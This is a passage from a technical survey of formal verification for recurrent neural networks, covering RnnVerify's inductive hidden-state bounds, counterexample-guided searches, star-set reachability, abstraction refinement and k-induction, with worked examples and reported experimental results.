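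The constraints on upper slopes are linear, because max(0, z) ≤ αt means that both 0 and z are at most αt. Lower slopes require the whole-number variables, because a lower bound on max(0, z) must be at most 0 or at most z, and a variable that is 0 or 1 can record which.

The MILP avoids the error described earlier because it does not use the rule about weakening after a failed check. For ReLU(2m + x), its constraints are α ≥ 0 and α(t − 2) ≤ 1, and minimising α gives 0. If the solver finds that no slopes satisfy the constraints, the layer has no inductive bounds of this form for the steps covered.

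The disadvantage is that the program contains a copy of the constraints for each time step up to T_max. Jacoby and colleagues still consider this much easier than unrolling because each program covers one layer instead of the whole network. Solving these programs was never the bottleneck in their experiments. If it became one, they suggest encoding only some of the time steps and adding others when the invariant check fails.

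For a layer that reads the network's inputs directly, two time steps are enough if the input range is constant. With the slopes fixed, the worst-case sum and the limit are both linear in t, so if the sum is within the limit at t = 1 and t = T_max, it is within the limit at every step between them. In the table above, the constraints for step 2 follow from those for steps 1 and 3. The same is true of lower limits, so a program for 500 steps need be no larger than one for two steps.

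If the property check fails with the slopes from the MILP, Jacoby and colleagues run the solver again with constraints that force tighter bounds. For example, if the current slopes are 3 and 7, they require the lower slope to be at least 3 + ε and the upper slope to be at most 7 − ε. They can tighten all the slopes or only some. A small ε may produce only a small improvement, so this can take many rounds.

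However, these extra rounds cannot help if the first solution was optimal. If two sets of bounds both pass the invariant check, any state that satisfies both leads to a state that satisfies both, so taking the tighter slope for each limit gives another set that passes. One set of inductive bounds is therefore the tightest in every slope, and minimising the total finds it. If that set fails the property check, no other set of slopes will pass both checks, and a constraint such as "at most 7 − ε" leaves the solver with no solution. Extra rounds can help only if the first solution was not the tightest, for example because the cost function left out some of the slopes or the solver stopped early.

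### Changing one slope at a time

For cases where the MILP is too slow, Jacoby and colleagues propose starting with arbitrary slopes and changing one at a time. If the bounds fail the invariant check, the search weakens one bound. If they pass it but fail the property check, the search tightens one. The slope to change and the size of the change can be chosen randomly or by a heuristic. Each change takes less computation than solving a MILP, but they found that the search tended to need more changes to reach suitable bounds.

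In the two-unit layer, with slopes of 15 for a and 10 for b, the bound on a fails at t = 3 because a's new value can reach 30 + 20 + 3 = 53, above the limit of 45. Weakening a's bound to a slope of 23 fixes this, but weakening b's bound makes the violation larger. The best repair is to tighten b's slope to 6, which lets a keep its slope of 15, but the rule never produces this repair because it only weakens bounds after a failed invariant check.

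Tightening has a similar problem. Slopes of α = 23 for a and β = 10 for b pass the invariant check for t ≤ 3, but α must be at least 2β + 3, so lowering a's slope alone makes the check fail. The search has to lower b's slope before it can lower a's. An algorithm that tries a first and concludes that the bounds can't be tightened will stop too early.

### Bounding the sum of two units

Even the best separate slopes for this layer get worse as the sequence gets longer, because they allow both units to be at their limits at once. Adding a bound on the sum avoids this. The following pair of bounds is not in the 2020 paper:

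b ≤ 6(t − 1) and a + b ≤ 12(t − 1).

Both hold at t = 1, when the memory units contain 0. If they hold at step t, then b′ ≤ b + 6 ≤ 6t, so the bound on b holds at the next step. For the sum a′ + b′, there are four cases:

- If both new values are 0, the sum is 0.
- If only a′ is positive, the sum is a + b − x, which is at most 12(t − 1) + 3.
- If only b′ is positive, the sum is at most 6t.
- If both are positive, a cancels out and the sum is 2b + x, which is at most 12(t − 1) + 3.

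In every case the sum is at most 12t, so the two bounds together are inductive for every t. Since b is never negative, the bounds also imply a ≤ 12(t − 1), which limits a to 228 at step 20. No separate slope for a works for every t, and the best separate slopes for t ≤ 20 allow a to reach 117·19 = 2,223 at step 20.

A feed-forward verifier can handle a bound on a sum as easily as a bound on one unit, because both are linear constraints. Deciding which sums to include is harder. A layer with eight memory units has 28 pairs, and some properties may depend on differences or on weighted sums of more than two units. Each additional bound adds a slope to find during the search and a conclusion to prove in the invariant check.

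### Using the counterexample itself

The searches described so far use only the SAT or UNSAT answer to each query, but a SAT answer also comes with a counterexample. For the invariant check, the counterexample is a state inside the candidate bounds together with the next state, which is outside them. This pair is called a counterexample to induction.

For example, the network ReLU(2m + x) with slope 1 fails the invariant check at t = 4 with m = 3 and x = −1, because the next state is m = 5 at t = 5, where the limit is 4. The bound can be repaired by raising the slope to at least 1.25, which admits the state with m = 5, or by lowering it below 1, which excludes the state with m = 3. A method that always weakens the bound after a failed check would choose the first repair, but here only the second leads to a proof for every t.

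Researchers in software verification have developed a method called ICE (for "implication counterexamples") that keeps both options open. *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (2017) credits the method to Garg and colleagues. A program called the learner proposes a candidate invariant, and another called the teacher checks it and returns a counterexample if it fails. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LimICE*, describe three kinds of counterexample, which correspond to these constraints on RNN bounds:

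- A positive counterexample is a state that the bounds must include, such as the initial state.
- A negative counterexample is a state that they must exclude because it leads to a forbidden output.
- An inductive counterexample is a pair of states. The bounds must exclude the first state or include both.

The pairs are necessary because a failed invariant check does not show whether the RNN can reach the first state in the pair. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (2015) notes that a teacher with only positive and negative examples cannot proceed when a candidate fails only the step condition. With pairs, a solver can act as the teacher without "guessing" what the counterexample indicates, as *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) puts it.

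Positive examples for an RNN would take little compute to collect, because running the network on sample inputs produces states it can reach, and valid bounds must include all of them. In the running example, one input of 3 leaves 3 in the memory unit at step 2, which rules out every slope below 3. Starting from this minimum takes one attempt to find a suitable slope, while the binary search needed six.

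Weakening is always the correct response to a pair when every current bound is at least as tight as the tightest inductive one. The first state of the pair is then inside every inductive set of bounds, so the second state must be too, and the search has to loosen the current bounds to include it. A search that starts with slopes of 0 and raises each one only as far as the counterexamples require will therefore never make the bounds looser than the tightest inductive ones. Houdini, an older program-verification algorithm that *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* lists as an example of ICE learning, also moves from stronger conditions to weaker ones, starting with many candidate conditions and dropping the ones that fail.

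On the two-unit layer with t ≤ 3, the first counterexamples raise the slopes from 0 to 3 for a and 6 for b. At t = 3 these slopes allow a = 6 and b = 12, and with x = −3 the new value of a is 21, so the slope for a must be at least 7. If the search uses whole-number slopes and the verifier returns the worst violation each time, the slope for a goes through 3, 7, 10, 12, 13, 14 and 15, where the check passes. With arbitrary real slopes, the same process approaches 15 without reaching it, because each round removes only a third of the remaining distance. The search would need to round the slopes up and have an upper limit for layers that have no inductive bounds.

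### Building a proof from several lemmas

Finding all the bounds at once is not always necessary. Fan and colleagues describe how IC3, a widely used verification algorithm, builds an invariant as a sequence of smaller conditions called lemmas. Each lemma must hold at the start and be inductive relative to the earlier ones, meaning its step check may assume both the earlier lemmas and the lemma itself. The process ends when the lemmas together rule out every bad state.

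The sum bound above has this structure. On its own, a + b ≤ 12(t − 1) fails the check at t = 2, where a = 0, b = 12 and x = 3 give new values of 9 and 18, whose sum of 27 exceeds the limit of 24. Once the search has proved b ≤ 6(t − 1), which rules out that state, the sum bound passes. The layer-by-layer search also uses earlier bounds to prove later ones, but it fixes their form and order in advance.

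Algorithms such as IC3 are called property-directed because they use the states that lead to a violation to decide which lemma to look for next. In the version by Fan and colleagues, each new lemma must exclude at least one known negative counterexample. For RNNs, this could help choose among the many possible sums. If the property check returned a false alarm with a and b both near their upper limits, the search would look for a linear condition that excludes that combination, instead of adding bounds for all 28 pairs in a layer of eight units. Fan and colleagues use a language model to propose the pieces of each lemma. Their tool solved 349 of 367 problems with linear invariants, but these problems were about loops in ordinary programs, not neural networks.

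Nobody appears to have published an ICE-style or IC3-style search for hidden-state bounds in RNNs. Jacoby and colleagues mention counterexample-guided search among the techniques they hoped to try. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses "property-directed" for a different method. It learns a finite automaton that approximates the RNN and checks the property on the automaton, using the property to guide both steps. The closest later work may be a framework by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti for systems of neural agents with memory, including agents based on RNNs. It combines invariant synthesis with a search for repeating runs and covers properties with no limit on the number of steps.

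## What the experiments of 2020 showed, and later tests

Jacoby and colleagues tested their tool RnnVerify on speaker recognition, where a network receives a voice sample and scores each possible speaker. RnnVerify gets its first slopes from the MILP, can tighten them a preset number of times, and sends both checks to Marabou, a verifier for feed-forward networks.

### The speaker-recognition queries

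Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks on VCTK, a collection of English speech from many speakers. Each network receives 40 numbers per time step and has one or two recurrent layers, followed by five layers of 32 neurons without memory and an output layer for 20 speakers. Each has about 220 neurons, of which only 2 to 8 in each recurrent layer have memory units. The name N4,2 means four memory units in the first recurrent layer and two in the second, and N8,0 means eight in a single recurrent layer.

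The property was adversarial robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the network's answer. For each of 25 randomly chosen inputs, Jacoby and colleagues repeated the same 40 numbers at every step and recorded which speakers had the highest and second-highest scores at step T_max. The query was whether changing each number by at most 0.01, possibly by different amounts at different steps, could bring the runner-up's score level with the winner's at step T_max. Six networks, 25 inputs and the 19 lengths from 2 to 20 gave 2,850 queries.

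RnnVerify finished all 2,850 queries and proved 1,919 of them (67%). The other 931 stayed undecided. The median time per query was 5.39 seconds and the mean 48.67, with a maximum of 5,701 seconds (about 95 minutes). The invariant checks, which try to prove the hidden-state bounds, took 85% of the total running time.

### Units per layer and sequence length

The appendix to the 2020 paper lists the results by network and length. The table below gives the number of proofs out of 25 at four lengths and the total out of 475 over all 19 lengths.

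| Network | Length 2 | Length 5 | Length 10 | Length 20 | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2,0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| N2,2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| N4,0 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| N4,2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| N4,4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| N8,0 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

The number of units sharing a layer seems to matter more than the total number. N2,2 and N4,0 both have four memory units, but RnnVerify proved every query for N2,2 and 71% for N4,0. N4,4 and N8,0 both have eight, and it proved 51% of queries for N4,4 and 13% for N8,0. This fits the behaviour of the two-unit layer in the previous section, where each unit's slope had to allow for the other unit being at its limit. Units in an earlier layer affect those in a later layer, but not the reverse.

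The experiments used only one trained network of each shape, so some of these differences could reflect how robust each network happened to be. For N8,0, however, later results below show that the difference came mostly from the bounds.

As sequences grew longer, most of the drop in the number of proofs came early, and it came sooner for networks with wider layers. For N8,0, the number of proofs fell from 25 at length 2 to 5 at length 3. For N4,4, it stayed at 25 up to length 6 and then fell to 9. The total for all six networks changed little beyond length 10, falling from 90 proofs out of 150 at that length to 87 at length 20. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the overall decline to the linear bounds, which loosen over time while the hidden values typically do not grow much.

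Solving time depended on the network as well as on length. For N2,0 the mean rose from 4.00 seconds at length 3 to 8.61 at length 20, but for N4,0 it rose from 17.06 to 264.39, even though the snapshot network stayed the same size. A short time could mean that the tool failed quickly. The mean for N4,4 dropped from 42.04 seconds at length 4 to 3.03 at length 7, where most of its queries were undecided.

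### The comparison with unrolling

Jacoby and colleagues also compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify, the unrolling tool from 2019. They could not use the six networks because of technical limits in RNSVerify, so they trained a smaller one with a single hidden layer. Both tools returned UNSAT on every query, but RnnVerify's running time grew much more slowly with input length. In a separate test with T_max = 180, RnnVerify proved the property in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had no answer after 24 hours.

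This is good evidence that the invariant method can need little computation even on long sequences. But the test used a small network for which linear bounds were enough. The test doesn't show that RnnVerify could prove anything about N8,0 at length 180, and the results at length 20 suggest that RnnVerify would usually fail.

The six larger networks may also be easier to unroll than the comparison implies. If the property concerns only the last step, only the recurrent layers need to be copied. Using the (t − 1)·n count, unrolling N8,0 to 20 steps adds 152 neurons to a network of about 220, not counting any that carry inputs forward. Jacoby and colleagues report no exact results for these networks, so their experiments do not show how many of the 931 undecided properties were true.

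### What the queries did not test

Each query compared the winner only with the runner-up. Suppose the top three scores are 5, 4 and 3.9. A small change to the input might raise the third score to 5.1 and leave the other two unchanged. The network would then name a different speaker, although the query would be UNSAT. Proving that the answer cannot change requires comparing the winner with all 19 other speakers.

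These extra comparisons could reuse the same hidden-state bounds, because the invariant check does not involve the output. Invariant checks took at least 85% of the time, so 18 more property checks of the same length would multiply the total time by at most 3.7. Some of them might need tighter bounds, but the results don't show how often.

Repeating one input at every step also made the problem easier, because each of the 40 numbers stayed within a range of width 0.02 for the whole sequence. Real speech changes continually, so the allowed range would move from step to step. The basic invariant check uses a single range, which would have to cover all of these ranges and could be much wider than 0.02. A wider range forces steeper slopes, so the 67% success rate may not hold for recorded speech.

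### Star reachability

Tran and colleagues criticised invariant inference because its over-approximation errors accumulate over time and leave results unknown, and because an invariant may need refining again when a new input arrives. At the control conference HSCC in 2023, they presented a method that computes the set of hidden states the RNN can reach at each step. It computes each set from the previous one, without unrolling the network.

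They represent these sets as star sets. A star set contains all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m,

where c is a centre, the v's are fixed vectors, and the α's (unrelated to the slopes of earlier sections) can take any values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. To move forward one step, the method multiplies the set of hidden states by H and the set of inputs by W, and then adds the two sets and the constants b. The result is another star set, which keeps the variables and constraints from all earlier steps. The method also accepts a different input set at each step, so it could handle a real recording directly.

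ReLU is the difficult part. If a neuron's input can be either positive or negative, the exact version splits the star set in two, one for each case. With n hidden units and p output neurons, this can produce 2^(Tn + p) star sets after T steps. The approximate version keeps a single set and encloses the ReLU in a triangle. For an input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the output y can be any number with

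y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The earlier pair of neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) with x between −3 and 3, shows why this can work better than separate bounds. Separate bounds let each output reach 3, so they allow a sum of 6. The star set retains the fact that both outputs come from the same x. The triangles limit the outputs to at most (x + 3)/2 and (3 − x)/2, so their sum is at most 3, which is the true maximum.

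Tran and colleagues tested the approximate version on the same six networks, inputs and lengths. These are their results at length 20, with proofs out of 25 and mean times in seconds:

| Network | RnnVerify proofs | Star proofs | RnnVerify time | Star time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2,0 | 25 | 23 | 4.98 | 0.08 |
| N2,2 | 25 | 9 | 8.31 | 91.68 |
| N4,0 | 12 | 25 | 150.75 | 0.13 |
| N4,2 | 15 | 18 | 14.07 | 14.28 |
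| N4,4 | 8 | 21 | 2.61 | 509.02 |
| N8,0 | 2 | 17 | 14.37 | 10.60 |

The two columns of proofs are for different properties. Tran and colleagues required the winning speaker to stay ahead of all the others, while RnnVerify compared only the top two. The star method therefore had the harder task, and each of its proofs also covers the runner-up. The times in this table are also not comparable with those from 2020, since RnnVerify's are lower here, probably because Tran and colleagues reran it on a faster computer.

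For wide layers, the star method proved many more properties than RnnVerify. On N8,0 at length 3, the star method proved 23 and RnnVerify proved 5. At least 18 of the 20 properties that RnnVerify left undecided were therefore true, and better bounds would have proved them.

On N2,2 the star method did worse, falling from 23 proofs at length 5 to 9 at length 20. Its over-approximation errors may have accumulated, or small changes to some of those inputs may really let a third speaker win. The approximate version of the method can't determine which.

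Its running time can also rise steeply with length, because every step adds variables and constraints. On N4,4 the mean time was 0.01 seconds at length 2, about 4 seconds at length 10 and 509 seconds at length 20. A faster setting estimates the range of each neuron instead of solving linear programs to find it. At length 20 this setting took less than half a second on average for every network and proved 89 of the 150 properties, compared with 113 for the slower setting and 87 for RnnVerify.

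Across all lengths, Tran and colleagues count 2,463 proofs for the slower setting and 2,191 for RnnVerify, an improvement of about 12%. But the RnnVerify results they report for each network add up to 1,918, close to the 1,919 reported in 2020. Using 1,918 as the RnnVerify total, the improvement is about 28%.

### The disputed proofs

The exact version of the star method raised doubts about some of the 2020 results. Tran and colleagues ran it on the small network from the RNSVerify comparison and found that 12 of the 25 inputs were not robust at length 20, although RnnVerify had reported proofs of robustness for all 12.

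These results may be consistent, because the 2020 queries covered only the runner-up and could all be UNSAT even if a third speaker can win. RNSVerify, an exact method, also returned UNSAT on all of them. Tran and colleagues give an example in which speaker 10 can overtake speaker 1, but they do not say whether speaker 10 was the runner-up.

When Tran and colleagues raised the allowed change from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still reported all 25 inputs as robust. This suggests an error in the program, although they did not identify one. Such an error might also have affected the results for N2,0 and N2,2, where RnnVerify never failed. These two networks account for 950 of its 1,919 proofs. Tran and colleagues ran the exact version only on the small network, so those 950 proofs have no exact check.

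The exact version was about ten times as fast as RNSVerify on average at length 20, but its running time varied greatly between inputs. Many inputs took a few hundredths of a second, while the slowest took 377.53 seconds. For that input, the number of star sets at lengths 5, 10, 15 and 20 was 3, 34, 377 and 4,181, roughly an elevenfold increase for every five steps. If this continued, there would be about 46,000 at length 25.

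### Abstraction refinement for fixed lengths

Researchers have since developed several other methods for sequences of a fixed length. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extends star sets to LSTMs, a type of RNN with gates that control what it stores. The gates multiply values, so the method also needs a star set for products. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) study RNNs whose output becomes their next input. They represent ReLU cases with variables that are either −1 or 1, so one set can cover many cases without being split. Their method can also work backwards from an unsafe state to the starting states that lead to it.

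A common way to verify robustness is to replace each activation function with an upper and a lower line and carry the resulting bounds through the whole sequence. If a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, for example, the lines might be (z + 1)/2 and z/2. These lines are 0.5 apart, and the resulting error carries into all later steps. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) reduces such errors by choosing planes that enclose a smaller volume and surface area.

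Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, instead split the problem where the approximation is worst. If the first proof attempt fails, their method picks one neuron at one time step whose input could be positive or negative. It considers the two cases separately and recomputes the bounds for later steps in each. Within each case, that neuron's ReLU no longer needs to be approximated. The proof succeeds only if both cases are proved, and either case can be split again.

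Splitting every such neuron would take exponential time, so Lin and Hong estimate how much each one affects the winning score. They keep the five with the largest estimated effect and split the earliest first, because tightening the bounds at an early step also tightens them at later steps.

They tested the method on 50 samples from each of several datasets. For each sample, they increased the allowed change in steps of 0.001 until the method without splitting failed, and then checked whether splitting could prove robustness at that size. These are the results for ReLU networks with 64 hidden units, where all 50 samples reached the splitting stage:

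| Dataset | Sequence length | Proofs recovered out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, read as sequences | 8 | 32 |
| | 12 | 26 |
| | 24 | 12 |
| | 32 | 12 |
| Handwritten digits, as pen strokes | 30 | 10 |
| | 35 | 6 |
| | 40 | 7 |
| | 45 | 3 |

The recovery rate falls as sequences get longer because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. On LSTMs with eight hidden units, splitting recovered 38 of 49 samples at length 2 but 15 of 50 at length 7. Splitting always increased the running time, especially for tanh networks, where it narrows the gap between the lines without closing it.

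These percentages can't be compared with RnnVerify's 67%, because Lin and Hong used different networks and data, measured the size of a change differently, and counted only samples on which a first method had already failed. They also did not run RnnVerify or the star method. But their networks have up to 128 hidden units, while RnnVerify proved only 2 of 25 properties at most sequence lengths with eight units in one layer. Their approach is therefore more promising than RnnVerify for a wide network and a short sequence of known length. A proof covers only that length, and a failed attempt leaves robustness undecided, as it does with RnnVerify.

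## k-induction: assuming several earlier steps

An invariant check can fail because of hidden states that the RNN never reaches. The slope search handles this by changing the bound. k-induction can keep the same bound and make the check easier to pass. It assumes that the bound holds at k consecutive steps and checks whether the bound can fail at the next one. An unreachable state then causes a failure only if it starts a sequence of k states that all satisfy the bound and are followed by one that violates it. With k = 1, this is the invariant check described earlier.

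### Origin in circuit verification

*Checking Safety Properties Using Induction and a SAT-Solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) described k-induction for digital circuits. Sheeran's *SAT-based verification* credits the idea to Stålmarck, who came up with it during a talk by Koen Claessen on inductive proofs about circuits. A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, has the same role for circuits as a feed-forward verifier has for networks.

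One of their examples is a three-bit ring counter (a, b, c). At each clock tick, every bit moves one place to the right and the last bit returns to the front. The circuit starts at (1, 0, 0), so it cycles through (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Sheeran and colleagues prove that exactly one bit is 1 at any time. Ordinary induction is enough, because the condition describes exactly the three reachable states.

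A weaker condition, "a and b are never both 1", needs a larger k:

- With k = 1, the step check fails because (1, 0, 1) satisfies the condition and leads to (1, 1, 0), which does not.
- With k = 2, it fails because (0, 1, 1) leads to (1, 0, 1) and then to (1, 1, 0).
- With k = 3, it passes. The only state that leads to (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 0), which already breaks the condition, so the run of good states cannot be any longer. The other bad state, (1, 1, 1), is its own only predecessor.

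The circuit's first three states satisfy the condition, which completes the proof.

In some circuits, assuming more earlier steps never makes the proof succeed. If unreachable good states form a cycle with an exit to a bad state, a run can go around the cycle any number of times before leaving it. Sheeran and colleagues therefore consider only runs in which no state repeats. A circuit has finitely many states, so these runs have a maximum length, and k-induction can prove any true property with a large enough k. This restriction adds about n² constraints for a run of length n, though most of the examples they had tried needed only a small k.

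For an RNN, this restriction does not guarantee success. Hidden values are real numbers, so a run can continue forever without repeating a state.

### The checks for an RNN

Write f(m, x) for the memory values that one step of the RNN produces from memory values m and input x. With k = 3, the step check uses three copies of the network in a row:

m′ = f(m, x), m″ = f(m′, x′), m‴ = f(m″, x″).

It asks whether the candidate bounds can hold for m at time t, for m′ at t + 1 and for m″ at t + 2, and then fail for m‴ at t + 3. The starting state m does not have to be one that the RNN can reach. For a general k, the method sends two queries to the verifier:

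- **Base check:** starting from a hidden state of 0, can allowed inputs break the bounds at any of the steps 1 to k?
- **Step check:** are there a time t ≥ 1, a hidden state and k allowed inputs for which the bounds hold at steps t to t + k − 1 but fail at step t + k?

If both checks are UNSAT, the bounds hold at every step the step check covers. The base check proves them for steps 1 to k. The step check then proves them for step k + 1 (with t = 1), step k + 2 (with t = 2), and so on. The property check can use the bounds as before.

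A property that can be proved with one value of k can also be proved with any larger value. If k + 1 good states can lead to a bad one, then removing the first state leaves k good states that lead to the same bad one. So if the step check is SAT for k + 1, it is also SAT for k. Changing a slope, however, can make a proof fail, because loosening a bound can make its own check fail.

The size of both queries depends on k, not on the sequence length. For the speaker-recognition network N8,0, which has eight memory units in one layer, a step check with k = 3 contains 24 recurrent ReLUs, whether the sequence has 20 steps or 500. Unrolling the same layer for 20 steps produces 160 recurrent ReLUs. The step check omits the layers without memory because the bounds concern only the hidden state.

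One can also apply k-induction directly to the output property, without any bounds on the hidden state. Each copy must then include the layers that compute the output, because the check assumes that the previous k outputs were acceptable. For N8,0, each copy has about 220 neurons.

The base check is exact because it starts from the RNN's true initial state. If it also tests for forbidden outputs, a SAT answer gives a real input sequence that violates the property. This can resolve whether some of the violations found with the snapshot network are real, but only within the first k steps.

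### The two-layer accumulator

Extra copies can make it possible to prove the bound that failed for the two-layer network in the section on finding bounds. In that network, the first neuron adds up inputs of at most 3, the second adds up the first neuron's values, and Jacoby and colleagues want to prove that the output stays below 60 for five steps. Their bound of 9(t − 1) on the second memory unit is true for those steps, but it fails the ordinary invariant check because the check allows the unit to reach 39 at step 5, where the bound is 36.

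The following calculation is not in the 2020 paper. It sets every weight to 1 and uses the first unit's bound of 3(t − 1), which ordinary induction proves. The aim is to show that the second unit's value at step 5 is at most 36.

With k = 2, the chain starts at step 3, where the bounds allow 6 in the first unit and 18 in the second. Two inputs of 3 add 9 and then 12 to the second unit, so it again reaches 18 + 9 + 12 = 39. At step 4 its value is 27, exactly the limit for that step, so the extra assumption does not exclude this run.

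With k = 3, the chain starts at step 2, where the limits are 3 and 9. Three inputs of 3 now give

9 + 6 + 9 + 12 = 36,

and the bound holds. The output at step 5 is therefore at most 36 + 15 = 51, which proves the property.

The difference comes from how loose the bound is at the step where the chain starts. The second unit's true maximum is 3, 9 and 18 at steps 2, 3 and 4, while the bound allows 9, 18 and 27, an excess of 6 at step 2 and 9 at steps 3 and 4. The chain carries this excess unchanged to step 5, where the true maximum is 30.

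Changing the slope and k together gives more options:

| k | Value reached at step 5 with slope 9 | Smallest slope that works | Output bound at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 12 | 63 |
| 2 | 39 | 10.5 | 57 |
| 3 | 36 | 9 | 51 |
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 45 |

So k = 2 also proves the property if the slope is 10.5 instead of 9. With k = 4, the chain starts at step 1, where the memory is 0, and the output bound equals the true maximum of 45.

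These checks must stop at step 5. The second unit's maximum grows with the square of t. At step 7 it can reach 63, but the bound 9(t − 1) allows only 54, so no k can prove that the bound holds at every step. The example also saves little work, because unrolling to step 5 takes four transitions and the proof with k = 3 uses three.

### A bound that k = 2 extends to every length

The saving is much larger in the two-unit layer from the same earlier section. With memory values a and b and an input x between −3 and 3, that layer computes

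a′ = ReLU(a + b − x) and b′ = ReLU(b − a + 2x).

With k = 1, no separate slope for a works at every t. With k = 2, the following bounds work for sequences of any length:

a ≤ 12(t − 1) and b ≤ 6(t − 1).

This result is not in the 2020 paper either. The bound on b passes with k = 1, since b rises by at most 6 per step. For a, suppose that both bounds hold at steps t and t + 1. The next value is a″ = ReLU(a′ + b′ − x′), and the proof needs a″ ≤ 12(t + 1). Since −x′ is at most 3, there are three cases:

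- If a′ and b′ are both positive, a cancels out of their sum, which is 2b + x. This is at most 12(t − 1) + 3, so a″ is at most 12t − 6.
- If b′ = 0, then a″ is at most a′ + 3. The assumption about step t + 1 gives a′ ≤ 12t, so a″ is at most 12t + 3.
- If a′ = 0, then a″ is at most b′ + 3, which is at most 6t + 3.

All three limits are below 12(t + 1). The base check passes because at step 2 the memory values are at most 3 and 6, within their limits of 12 and 6.

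At step 20 this limits a to 228, compared with 2,223 for the best separate slopes with k = 1. Adding a bound on a + b gave the same limit of 228, but someone had to think of that sum. With k = 2, the bounds still treat the units separately, but the step check contains the formulas for a′ and b′, so it accounts for both coming from the same a, b and x.

### A case that no k repairs

Some true properties fail the step check for every k. Consider a network with two memory units and no input:

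h₁′ = ReLU(h₁) and h₂′ = ReLU(h₂ + h₁).

Both units start at 0, so they stay at 0 forever, and the property h₂ ≤ 1 is true. But if both units started at 0.25, h₂ would take the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25. Those are four good states followed by a bad one, so the step check fails with k = 4. For any other k, starting both units at 1/k gives k good states and then a bad one.

Excluding repeated states does not help, because h₂ has a new value each time. The full algorithm by Sheeran and colleagues also stops once it has checked every run from the initial state that has no repeated states. This extra test settles the example immediately, since (0, 0) leads only to itself. It would not if the network had another unit that could store a new input value at each step, because runs from the initial state could then continue forever without repeating a state.

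Adding the condition h₁ ≤ 0 makes k = 1 sufficient. The condition holds at the start, and ReLU(h₁) is 0 whenever h₁ ≤ 0, so it is inductive. It also keeps h₂′ at or below ReLU(h₂), so h₂ cannot rise above 1. In the linear template, this condition is the upper bound on h₁ with slope 0.

The same thing happens in the earlier example of a number s that starts at 1 and becomes 3s − 2 at each step. The condition s ≤ 2 always holds, but k-induction can't prove it with any k. With k = 3, for instance, s = 10/9 leads to 4/3, then 2, then 4. Starting above 1 but closer to it gives a longer run of good states. Because s is a real number, it can start close enough to 1 to make this run as long as needed, whereas a circuit has only finitely many states.

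### Choosing between a larger k and a better bound

A larger k helps when unreachable states inside the bounds soon lead outside them, or when the bounds miss a relation between units that the network's formulas impose. Increasing k requires more copies of the network but no new insight into it. It does not help when an unreachable state can stay inside the bounds for any number of steps before leaving. The proof then needs a condition that excludes such states, and finding one may require a different slope or template.

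Different bounds can use different values of k. In the accumulator, the first unit's bound needs only k = 1, and the proof for the second unit can then assume that bound at every step of the chain. Proving the easy bounds first limits the larger queries to the units that need them.

But larger values of k complicate the search for slopes. Jacoby and colleagues can find all the slopes for a layer with one MILP because, with k = 1, every memory value is at one of its limits in the worst case. In a longer chain, the values in the middle also have to satisfy the bounds, and they pass through further ReLUs, so the worst case is harder to write down in advance. A simpler approach would be to keep the slopes that the MILP finds for k = 1 and try smaller ones with k = 2 if the property check fails.

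### whiRL 2.0

Amir and colleagues applied k-induction to neural network controllers in 2021 with a tool called whiRL 2.0. The controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, are feed-forward networks, so nothing passes directly from one call of the network to the next. The steps are linked through the environment, which responds to each decision and supplies the next input.

The three systems are Aurora, the internet sending-rate controller described earlier; Pensieve, which picks the resolution of the next piece of a video; and DeepRM, which assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. Aurora's network has 48 hidden ReLUs and takes as input three statistics about each of the last ten rate changes. At each step, a new set of statistics is added and the oldest set is dropped. The step query includes this as a constraint, so consecutive inputs must agree on the observations they share, which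 reduces the search considerably.

Amir and colleagues study safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For liveness, they search for k consecutive states, starting from any state, in which the good thing does not happen. If no such sequence exists, the good thing happens at least once in every k steps. The tool alternates this search with a search for violations starting from an initial state, and raises k by 1 until one search is conclusive or time runs out.

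These are the results they reported for k-induction:

| System | Property | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Lasting excellent conditions eventually lead to a higher rate | 2 | A few seconds |
| Aurora | Lasting poor conditions eventually lead to a lower rate | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | Under poor conditions, the resolution goes down before the download ends | 1 | About 20 minutes |

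The two Aurora queries contain 96 and 240 hidden ReLUs, so the difference in time gives some idea of how much longer a query with a larger k can take. Sheeran and colleagues had warned that failed attempts at small values of k can take much longer than the successful one, and advised against always starting with the smallest k.

The Pensieve result needs only one copy of the network. Each query fixed the download time at a value between 4 and 15 seconds, in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the proof does not cover times between those values.

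Aurora also avoids the main difficulty that k-induction has with RNNs, which is that the step query can fail because of an unreachable starting state. Amir and colleagues treated every state as a possible initial state, because the controller should recover from any situation, so no starting state is unreachable. Even without that choice, an impossible set of observations would drop out of Aurora's inputs after ten steps, whereas an RNN can keep an impossible value forever, as h₁ does in the example above.

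### The invariant search in whiRL 2.0

whiRL 2.0 also includes the binary search for Aurora's largest rate decrease, described earlier. Amir and colleagues call such limits on a single decision invariants. Each attempt needs one query about one copy of the network, and the search takes a few seconds.

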